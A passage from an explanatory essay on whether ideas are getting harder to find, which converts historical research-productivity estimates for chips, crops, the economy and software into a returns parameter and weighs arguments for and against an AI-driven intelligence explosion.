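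Asterisk gives figures from the 2025 version of the study. The average firm's patents per research dollar rose by 50 percent after 1977, although the ratio varies too much for the increase to be certain. Breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. But the stock market value of the average patent fell.

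The magazine attributes the missing growth to weaker competition. It cites research showing that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that lagging firms now catch up with the leaders more slowly. If so, a good invention would improve a smaller part of the economy than it used to.

Another reading is possible because patents have no fixed size. If a typical patent once improved a technology by 3 percent and now improves it by 1 percent, patents per researcher can rise while progress per researcher falls. The steady link between patents and firm growth does not rule this out, because it comes from comparing firms. If patents shrank equally everywhere, firms with faster patent growth would still grow faster than the others. The shrinkage could appear as lower average growth for all firms, which Fort and colleagues found.

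If every patent is the same percentage improvement, as in Kortum's interpretation, their results imply a β of zero or less for invention itself. The positive β in economy-wide data would then come from markets. This could partly explain the national productivity results, but it does not explain those for chips, where progress per researcher fell on a measure that does not depend on which firms gain market share.

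Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, also use patents but separate research workers from research equipment. Between 1968 and 2019, the productivity of research workers rose by about 1 percent a year. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment of 0.7 to 0.8, and a value below 1 means that neither can easily replace the other. They conclude that research is short of equipment, not ideas. If so, progress per unit of spending could fall because of a poor mix of inputs, and an estimate of β that doesn't account for the mix would be too high.

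### The talent of researchers

When a profession expands, it may have to recruit less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Over that time researchers' share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Most of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of workers with a degree rose from about 10 to 37 percent, so graduates became a less select group. A smaller share of graduates went into research, and this greater selectivity slightly offset the fall.

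Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. Earnings among researchers and other graduates became more unequal as both groups grew, as one would expect if newcomers were less able than existing members. Researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher.

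The main weakness is the assumption that selection caused the whole increase in graduates' pay inequality. If other forces widened pay differences, the estimated fall in ability is too large. But the July 2026 appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* gives two other kinds of evidence of a fall. Scientists and engineers from a survey begun in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude scores than those from a similar survey begun in 1979, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent.

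Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages to correct for falling talent among researchers. Ekerdt and Wu show why this correction can fail. Research spending is the price of a unit of ability multiplied by the total ability employed, and the average researcher's wage is the same price multiplied by average ability. Dividing spending by that wage gives total ability divided by average ability, which is the number of researchers and does not adjust for their talent.

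Dividing research spending by a wage corrects for weaker recruits if the wage belongs to a group whose ability has not changed. Bloom and colleagues used the pay of male graduates, but Ekerdt and Wu estimate that graduates' average ability fell. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They got similar results when they repeated the calculations with national income per person instead, so the declines in research productivity do not depend on that wage.

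Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment roughly halves β in their example. The number of researchers grows by 2.6 percent a year and total factor productivity by 1.5 percent, which makes β about 1.7. The fall in ability is equivalent to about 1.2 percent a year, so effective research grows by only 1.4 percent and β is about 0.9. Falling ability does not explain all of the decline in research productivity, however. Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold decline across the economy between the 1960s and the 2000s, and a halving of ability leaves a fourfold decline unexplained.

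Ekerdt and Wu call this effect transitional because researchers' average ability stops falling once their share of the labor force stops rising. Duplication, which λ describes, would continue as long as the number of researchers grew.

### Defensive research

Some research protects a firm's position without advancing technology much. For example, a company may develop a slightly different version of a product only to get around a competitor's patent. If such work has taken up a growing share of research budgets, useful research effort has grown more slowly than recorded effort, and β is lower than it seems.

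The evidence is indirect. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that research had a growing effect on manufacturing firms' total factor productivity between 1976 and 2018, and that the gain from an additional dollar of research also rose sharply. These results are hard to reconcile with a shortage of ideas. The paper attributes the stagnation of overall productivity growth to research becoming obsolete sooner, and finds that technological rivalry between firms rose sharply.

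A competitor's better product can make an older one obsolete and still be an advance, though a smaller one than the competitor's own gain suggests, so rivalry is not quite the same as defensive research. There is also a limit to how much of the decline purely defensive work can explain. If its share of research rose from zero to half, useful effort would be half the recorded total, which would account for a factor of two. To explain the whole 18-fold decline in chips, the useful share would need to have fallen from 100 percent to below 6 percent.

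### The burden of knowledge

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones proposed that innovation gets harder because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Bloom and colleagues report that his article, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, documents two trends that fit this account. Inventors now get their first patent at an older age, and research teams have grown.

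Longer training probably explains little of the measured decline. Most students are not on research payrolls, so extra years of education reduce the number of working researchers more than they reduce each one's output. Specialization could explain more of it. If each person masters a narrower part of a field, a project that one engineer could once complete needs several, and progress per researcher falls.

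Unlike falling talent, this burden belongs in β for human researchers, because it grows as the stock of knowledge grows. Removing it from β would make a forecast of human research too optimistic. The burden also overlaps with the evidence on talent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the weaker patent records of recent inventors could partly reflect the time they need to learn their field, so including both effects in full could count part of the decline twice.

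### New product lines

Case studies of corn or chips can miss researchers' moves to newer technologies, such as from steam power to electricity and then to semiconductors. Nintil compares this to mining, where each mine holds a finite amount of ore and miners have to keep opening new ones.

Bloom and colleagues answer with the extreme case of Romer's model, in which all growth comes from inventing new products. Economy-wide figures include new products, so if research productivity were constant in that case, the figures would show it. They show a decline, so new product lines have not been enough to prevent one.

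An estimate of β from one line of technology measures how fast returns diminish for researchers who stay in it. If researchers can switch to a different approach when the old one is nearly exhausted, the estimate is too high for the field as a whole.

### Which explanations carry over to AI researchers

The talent explanation depends most clearly on researchers being human. A company that runs a second copy of an AI system gets a researcher as able as the first, so adding copies does not lower average ability. Much of the burden of knowledge also arises because each person has to learn a field separately and takes that knowledge with them when they retire. A developer can instead train one system and copy it, and that system may cover subjects that would take a team of specialists. Some of the burden would remain, since a growing body of knowledge could make the system more expensive to train.

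Weak competition can reduce the economic growth from an invention without making the invention harder to find. It would therefore limit AI research's effect on national income more than it limits how fast AI software improves. The Economic Innovation Group, a policy organization, discusses this in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. If Bloom and colleagues are right about the cause of slow growth, adding AI researchers is the obvious remedy, but Fort and colleagues' results call that into question. Defensive research could continue with AI researchers because it comes from rivalry between companies.

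Other causes lie in the research itself. If experiments need equipment that extra workers cannot replace, AI researchers will need it too, in the form of experimental compute. They will also run out of easy improvements, and could also escape this by finding a new approach. In Kortum's model of random draws, for example, the chance that a new technique beats the best existing one does not depend on whether a person or a machine tries it. Nintil objects that tools also improve, and asks why projects should get harder faster than tools get better. A β of zero would mean that the two keep pace exactly, which the theory does not guarantee.

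Errors in measuring output and the choice between additive and exponential growth don't depend on who does the research, so better measurement would change the estimate of β for both people and AI systems.

Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment for talent, which accounts for the sorting, lowers β for American total factor productivity from about 1.7 to about 0.9. With β below 1, AI systems that do all the research would speed up progress if λ were 1 and nothing else held them back.

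## From falling research productivity to the returns parameter

Research productivity falls whether β is 0.9 or 1.7, but if λ is 1, AI researchers would speed up progress only at the lower value. The two cases differ in the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. AI systems that do all the research speed up progress if r is above 1. Economists' estimates of r from historical records range from about 0.14 for corn to about 5 for chips.

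### Deriving the returns from two growth rates

Under balanced growth, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of the technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

Suppose research effort in a field grows by 4 percent a year and the technology improves by a steady 2 percent a year. Then r is 2/4, or 0.5, and each doubling of effort produces half a doubling of the technology, or an improvement of about 41 percent. Bloom and colleagues derive the same relation for the case where λ is 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the "return to R&D" and propose to measure it for AI from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and of AI companies' research effort.

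Using this ratio avoids having to separate λ from β, which is hard to do with historical data. If a technology grows by 35 percent a year while effort grows by 7 percent, a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2 fit the record, but so do a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1. Both pairs give an r of 5. An economist who wrongly assumes that λ is 1 will get the wrong β, but dividing 1 by that β still gives the right r.

Dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research gives r only if output growth was steady. Corn yields grew by about 1.4 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, and breeding research grew by about 7.8 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.18. But yield growth slowed over the period, so even this increase in research was too small to keep growth constant. Bloom and colleagues' β for corn, 7.2, accounts for the slowdown and gives an r of 0.14.

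### When research effort grows with the technology

In the historical cases, research effort grew because companies and governments hired more people. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that every doubling of the technology doubles research effort, so that S = k · A, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of the technology = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

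If λ is greater than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the exponent on A is positive and the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. If r equals 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate.

The reason is that a field whose technology has doubled needs more researchers to keep growing at the same rate, and the doubling may supply more or fewer than it needs. When r is 5, the field needs a fifth of a doubling in researchers, or about 15 percent more. The doubled technology supplies 100 percent more, and the surplus speeds up progress. When β is 3.4 and λ is 1, the field needs more than ten times as many researchers, but the doubled technology supplies only twice as many.

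Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to four values of r, with λ equal to 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| | r = 5 (β = 0.2) | r = 1.25 (β = 0.8) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 0.29 (β = 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Second doubling | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | 12 months | 5.3 years |
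| Third doubling | 4.0 months | 9.1 months | 12 months | 28 years |
| Fourth doubling | 2.3 months | 7.9 months | 12 months | 147 years |
| Fifth doubling | 1.3 months | 6.9 months | 12 months | 776 years |
| Time for all five | 26 months | 46 months | 60 months | 957 years |

When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, about 28 months if r is 5 and about 93 months if r is 1.25. No real technology can do this, and software must eventually approach limits to its efficiency, so the equation can describe only part of the path. When r is below 1, progress continues indefinitely, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

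The speed of the change also depends on λ. If r is 5 because λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last, compared with 0.57 when λ is 1 and r is still 5. Progress still accelerates, but more gradually. A forecaster therefore needs only r to predict the direction of change, but also needs λ to predict dates.

The threshold of 1 applies only if research effort rises in full proportion to the technology. If a doubling of the technology raises effort by only half a doubling, for example because people still do part of the work, r has to exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying r by how strongly AI capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency and by how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs.

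They also roughly estimated whether AI development now meets this condition. They measured capabilities with an index from the research group Epoch AI and calculated that, to meet it, each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. AI engineers' reports of how much the systems help them suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues find that it has been getting stronger.

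### Converting the historical estimates

Research productivity falls whenever β is above 0, but progress with full feedback slows only when β is above λ. We therefore can't infer from ideas getting harder to find whether AI research would speed up or slow down. We can't infer it from the annual rate of decline either. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year in chips and about 5 percent a year in the American economy, but r is far above 1 in chips and far below 1 in the economy.

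The table converts the β values in Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper into r. For crops, the two values correspond to the narrow and broad definitions of research effort.

| Technology or sample | β | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, transistor density | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed US firms, market value | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Listed US firms, sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed US firms, sales per worker | 1.1 | 0.9 |
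| Listed US firms, employment | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Cotton (narrow / broad) | 2.5 / −0.9 | 0.4 / not defined |
| Wheat (narrow / broad) | 6.8 / 3.7 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| Soybeans (narrow / broad) | 6.3 / 3.8 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Corn (narrow / broad) | 7.2 / 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
| New drugs, cancer, heart disease | No comparable value | No comparable value |

Cotton has no r under the broad definition because its research productivity rose. That makes β negative, so there is no balanced growth from which to calculate the ratio.

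Medicine has no estimate of β because its output is not a percentage improvement. Suppose regulators approve 30 new drugs in a year. That is growth of 10 percent if doctors already have 300 drugs and 2 percent if they have 1,500, so β would depend on which older drugs are counted. Years of life saved raise the same difficulty. Bloom and colleagues could show that medical research productivity had fallen without settling this question, but they could not calculate β.

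The estimates for firms, which measure technology only indirectly, lie on both sides of the threshold of 1, so modest errors could move them across it. The figure for the American economy is further from 1 but depends on how one counts research. Ekerdt and Wu's count of researchers implies an r of about 0.6, or about 1.1 after they adjust for talent.

Chips are the only field in the table where r is well above 1, and a simple calculation confirms its value. Transistor density doubled about every two years for 43 years, or 21.5 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.1.

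The result holds whichever companies are counted. The smallest industry-wide estimate of growth in chip research, an 8-fold rise, gives an r of about 7, and the largest, a 26-fold rise, gives about 4.6. Counting only Intel, whose research grew 347-fold from a tiny base, still gives about 2.5. Using transistor density to measure progress matters more, because a doubling of density may not be comparable with a doubling of crop yields.

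### Why chip research productivity fell so fast

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though returns diminish more mildly in chips, because chips improve much faster. The annual decline in research productivity is β multiplied by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, this is 0.2 × 35 percent, or 7 percent a year. For the economy, it is 3.4 × 1.5 percent, or about 5 percent.

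Research productivity falls much less per doubling in chips than in the economy as a whole. Each doubling of transistor density lowered chip research productivity by about 13 percent, while a doubling of the economy's total factor productivity lowers research productivity by about 90 percent. Transistor density doubled 21 times in the time it took total factor productivity to double about once.

Chips advanced so far partly because the industry kept hiring researchers. The equation implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of 21, and research productivity would have fallen about fourfold instead of 18-fold. The extra researchers brought the industry to a level of technology where further progress was harder, so the expansion of research caused much of the measured decline in productivity.

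Bloom and colleagues attribute the expansion to demand. Many other industries use computer chips, a general-purpose technology, so companies found it worthwhile to pay for better ones even as each improvement took more work. They write that research grew faster in this sector than in any other part of the economy. That is a slight exaggeration, since their own figures show faster growth in corn-breeding research, although the extra breeders achieved much less.

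### Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses falling research productivity as an argument against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require growth to stay fast over a very long range. Thorstad points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is much slower than most believers in an explosion expect.

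Thorstad begins by claiming that ideas run out in most fields. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first and each later catch takes longer. He cites Scannell's figures for new drugs, and an agricultural study which found that developed countries raised research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent.

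Thorstad then argues that computing is no exception. Moore's law continued only because the industry made up for falling research productivity with enormous increases in labor and capital. He considers such increases unsustainable and notes that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade or thought it had already ended.

He thinks AI systems doing research could not escape the problem. He accepts that the burden of knowledge weighs less on them than on people, but he holds that running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries early, which leaves harder ones for whoever comes next.

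Finally, an intelligence explosion would involve many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad argues that even a slight fall in research productivity per round would add up to a very large one and hold back the growth of intelligence.

All of these claims can be true while progress accelerates. In the idea production function, they mean that β is above 0 for AI research, no matter who does it, but progress slows only if β is above λ. Thorstad explains in a footnote that his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, whereas the amount of research in an intelligence explosion is not fixed.

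Small declines in research productivity compound, but increases in research effort can compound faster. If β is 0.2, as in chips, twenty doublings of the technology reduce research productivity 16-fold. If effort rises in proportion to the technology, it increases about a million-fold over the same period, which far outweighs the decline. If β is 3.4, a single doubling reduces research productivity more than tenfold and only doubles effort, so progress slows at once. Thorstad's conclusion therefore follows if AI software resembles crops or the wider economy, but not if it resembles chips.

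Thorstad also says that even some arguments for an explosion, such as models by Tom Davidson and David Roodman, assume diminishing research productivity. He presents this as a concession to his side, but it also means that a model can have both diminishing research productivity and explosive growth.

### The opposite reading of the chip data

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, a researcher then associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the same chip data to argue for an intelligence explosion. He compared the 18-fold rise in the research workforce with a million-fold rise in computing per dollar. The first is just over four doublings and the second is about 20, so computing per dollar doubled between four and five times for each doubling of the workforce.

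Shulman then supposed that AI systems replace the human engineers. Twice as much computing power can run twice as many AI workers, so each doubling of computing roughly doubles the research workforce, or has a larger effect if the extra computing is also used to train more capable systems. The industry needs only a fraction of that increase to offset the growing difficulty of research. The rest speeds up the next doubling, which leaves even more to spare. The r = 5 column of the table of paths shows this pattern.

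Shulman said the argument works only as long as computing power can supply everything the research needs, because any other necessary input would eventually become a bottleneck. He added that progress must stop at physical limits. He thought the ratio had already fallen somewhat as Moore's law neared its end, but by less than one might expect, because the growth of research had slowed too.

Chips are also a slow route to an explosion, because a better chip design helps only with chips that factories have yet to make. A developer can install better software on every chip it already owns. Shulman told Patel that he expected software to lead the acceleration for this reason. For predicting a software-led acceleration, the r of 5 is useful mainly as evidence about how returns to research can behave, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely software resembles hardware.

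Shulman had done a version of this analysis about ten years earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that the central question was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking power comes from using existing thinking power to build better minds or faster computers.

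Yudkowsky illustrated this with a nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. He called this average k and used it to distinguish three forecasts for AI. If k is below 1, attempts at self-improvement fizzle out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises economic growth. If it is far above 1, an AI system improves itself explosively.

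The number k resembles r, but the threshold of 1 has a different meaning for each. A nuclear reaction grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, if k is slightly above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. A technology with r above 1 grows at a rising percentage rate, and one with r below 1 still improves, but more and more slowly.

Yudkowsky took his chip evidence from Intel, which had spent exponentially more on research and factories. The computing power of its processors had doubled faster than that spending. He then offered a deliberately naive forecast. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, engineers who run on computers would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and computing speed would become infinite after 36 months.

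This forecast ignores the 18-fold increase in human research, which amounts to assuming β is 0. With Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2, the doublings take 18 months, then 10.3, then 5.9, and so on, and the total rises only from 36 months to about 42. Yudkowsky did not believe the 36-month figure himself, but thought the calculation gave a hint about the direction of change.

Yudkowsky challenged the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extended the historical trend of Moore's law past the date when computers would far exceed the human brain, to explain why chips should keep improving on the old schedule once much faster minds were designing them. Kurzweil's impromptu answer, as Yudkowsky recalls it, suggested that the work might become harder at the same rate as the designers improved. In the idea production function, this requires r to be exactly 1, and there is no reason to expect that.

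Yudkowsky went further and claimed that if difficulty rose steadily and fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved the exponential progress in chips that they did. That is not true in general. The American economy grew roughly exponentially with an r of about 0.3, because research effort grew exponentially too. In chips, the speed of progress is evidence against an r below 1. Chip research grew by about 7 percent a year, so with an r below 1, density would have grown by less than 7 percent a year in the long run, but it grew by 35 percent.

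Thorstad draws his examples mostly from drugs and crops, and Shulman draws his from chips. Yudkowsky warned against settling the question by choosing a favorite precedent. He listed many growth records, some of which suggest an explosion and some of which don't. In one that doesn't, exponentially more computing power had produced only linear gains in a given chess program's rating. He recommended building a causal model that could account for all the records together. For the returns to research, this means explaining why r is so much higher in chips than in crops before deciding which of them AI software is like.

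### Thorstad's other grounds

Besides his argument from research productivity, Thorstad argues that predicting an explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs unusually strong evidence, not just a few suggestive observations. Growth that is fast today may level off, as world population growth has begun to do.

Thorstad applies this to an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers pointed to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose abilities differed only modestly from an average person's but whose designs differed enormously. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

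Shulman's argument is less open to this objection, because the chip record covers more than forty years and about twenty doublings, including the period when chip research was getting much harder. But it is the record of one technology, and it can't establish that returns in software would stay high over an equally long range.

Bottlenecks could slow progress even if r is above 1. If a computation has ten equally long steps and a developer can speed up only nine of them, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad argues that self-improvement depends on many processes, from mining materials to building factories, and that a single process that is hard to speed up would delay the rest. In the model, the supply of useful research would then no longer double when the technology does.

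Thorstad's physical constraints apply most directly to hardware. He notes that transistors in the best circuits had become only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chip factories cost billions of dollars. An AI system can improve software on existing chips without smaller transistors, but it still needs computing power for experiments, and no program can become infinitely efficient.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about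 33 million times more intelligent, a claim he thinks few people would accept.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would become millions of times more intelligent, but a weaker reason to doubt that research would speed up. Shulman's argument requires only that twice the computing power can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is any smarter. A larger workforce of the same ability may duplicate some work, but λ, and therefore r, already accounts for that.

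### AI proofs and the supply of easy discoveries

Thorstad claimed that ideas run out because of the problems, not the researchers. This was hard to test at the time because almost all researchers were human, but it can now be tested in mathematics. People had worked on many famous open problems for decades, so if researchers' abilities made little difference, there should have been few easy solutions left for AI systems to find.

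In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of these problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. They include results on 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. djbinder considers the events of these months unprecedented in the history of science.

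The solutions were also cheap. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of computing each, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so if the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the project cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. A few of the hardest results took more computing, including a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis that did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

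The number of discoveries within reach therefore depends on the researcher as well as the problem. AI systems could easily solve many problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve. Only 21 percent of the results came from finding a counterexample, which a lucky search could do. If fields such as AI software also contain many problems that are hard for humans but easy for AI, AI systems could make rapid progress even where human researchers had slowed down.

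But Thorstad's claim is about what happens after that, and the evidence on that is more favorable to him. OpenAI's model got no result on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted. Some problems were clearly much harder for it than others, and it has now solved many of those it could solve in three hours, so an AI system of the same ability would find the remaining problems harder. In the idea production function, more capable researchers raise the growth rate at a given level of technology, either through the constant c or by adding to effective research effort, but they do not by themselves change β.

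New results can also make further problems easier, which partly offsets the loss of easy ones. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the October release cite the step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The solution to another famous problem, whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two further results from the same release. The parameter β measures the net effect of this help and the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Nobody can calculate β for mathematics, because doing so requires a percentage growth rate and there is no agreed measure of the field's level.

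Mathematics also differs from AI development in what counts as progress. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected mathematicians to find some once they understood the ideas. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language. AI researchers usually need experimental compute to test a new training method, because they have to train a system with it. Even if they had as many ideas left to discover as mathematicians had, they could still use them up more slowly.

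## Direct estimates for software

A forecast by analogy depends heavily on whether AI software resembles chips or crops, but some researchers have estimated r for software directly. Erdil and colleagues did so for a chess program, image recognition, reinforcement learning (training an AI system by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical solver. Their central estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5. The data on language models are poorer, and estimates of r for them depend strongly on how fast one thinks the software has been improving.

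### Two methods of estimation

The simpler method, dividing the technology's growth rate by that of research effort, needs only two averages and is exact under balanced growth.

The other method fits the whole idea production function to a detailed record. Solving the equation gives the progress between two dates:

A₂^β − A₁^β = β · c · (total of S^λ between the two dates)

The research done in the interval therefore determines how far A^β rises. Real progress is more erratic, so Erdil and colleagues add a random term and use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the values of λ and β that make the observed record most probable. They repeat the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to estimate how uncertain the result is.

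This fit needs many observations of the technology's level, but most fields of software have only one figure, an average growth rate over several years. For these fields, Erdil and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They start with a very wide range of possible values and use the growth rate to narrow it.

### Computer chess

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, have kept unusually complete records, including estimates of how many Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, each new version gains. Stockfish also gains points when it has more time to think, so Erdil and colleagues could convert a gain in rating into an equivalent gain in computing power. They counted about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They had 255 observations between 2013 and 2024.

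They measured research effort by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which developers try out proposed changes. The count reflects computing power as well as people's work.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full equation gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates of r differ by a factor of almost three, and the threshold of 1 lies between them.

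Dividing the growth rates overstates r here because it attributes all of the program's growth to rising research effort, although a team of constant size also makes progress. If the number of tests had stayed constant, dividing by its growth rate of zero would have given an infinite r, however hard the work was becoming. At the fitted values, a 23 percent annual rise in testing supports balanced growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish improved nearly three times as fast, so according to the equation it was still far from balanced growth and slowing towards it. The same error is probably much smaller for chips, where growth held steady for four decades.

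Erdil and colleagues show that division can also work outside balanced growth if λ is large, because the latest and largest research effort then accounts for most of the progress. In chess, λ is too low for this.

An r of 0.83 is just over one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out a value above the threshold. The fitted exponents also imply a gradual slowdown. If AI systems did all the research and effort rose in proportion to efficiency, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the one before.

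The chess data do show that testing is related to progress. If research effort had no influence, a model with a free λ would fit this much better than one with λ fixed at zero only about 0.4 percent of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the observations and used them to predict the rest. The later observations were about 16 times as probable under the model with a free λ. But developers may run more tests when the program seems promising, so progress could be partly causing effort. A single jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network, also makes up a noticeable part of the record.

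### Solvers, image recognition and reinforcement learning

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues took rates of progress from earlier studies. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. A SAT solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a group of shops.

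| Field and period | What efficiency measures | Doubling time of efficiency | Doubling time of authors | r by division | r by Bayesian method (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Computing power for training | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Amount of experience needed for training | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
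| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Computing power for solving | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Computing power for solving | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

The doubling times for authors follow from the other columns, and they show that a high r need not come from fast progress. Image recognition improved much faster than SAT solvers, but its r is lower because its number of authors grew faster by an even larger factor.

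All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that field has the roughest measure of progress. Erdil and colleagues based that measure on a paper which found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

Before seeing any data, Erdil and colleagues allowed r to lie anywhere from about 0.03 to 37, with a median of 1. One growth rate per field narrowed this range considerably, but they could not check whether the equation fits the field at all, because that takes more than one observation. The starting assumptions also influence the results. Every estimate in the table lies between the initial median of 1 and the value from division, and for linear programming the difference is large.

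Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, gives chess the most weight because it has the best data. The researchers call it very plausible that r exceeds 1 in software, but do not consider the evidence strong. One reason is that the figures for image recognition and reinforcement learning are for training efficiency, while the threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI systems, which determines how many AI researchers a given set of computers can support.

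### Does measured research effort explain productivity?

Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States economy from 1948 to 2014. Their r of 0.25 is close to the 0.27 from dividing growth rates and to Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 0.3. But the equation fits almost as well with λ set to zero, which would mean that research effort has no influence on productivity. If λ were zero, chance would produce a difference in fit at least this large about 13 percent of the time, so by the usual statistical standards the data do not establish that measured research effort affected productivity.

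λ and β are hard to tell apart because productivity and research effort both rose smoothly for decades, with a correlation of 0.974. For this purpose, the 66 annual observations contain about as much information as three unrelated ones. One would expect a smooth rise in productivity whether growing research effort or something else drove it.

An estimate of r from such data therefore assumes that the recorded research caused the growth. Dividing one growth rate by another produces a number whether or not they are connected. Erdil and colleagues conclude that someone who rejects the assumption has little reason to trust the estimate for the economy, or even the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. They think a similar criticism applies to the other fields Bloom and colleagues studied.

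A literal λ of zero is hard to believe, since chips and drugs do not improve without research. It is more plausible that recorded spending is a poor measure of the research that mattered, in which case the true r could be higher or lower than the estimate. Of the five software fields, only chess has enough observations for this test, and its data pass.

### Comparing language models with their researchers

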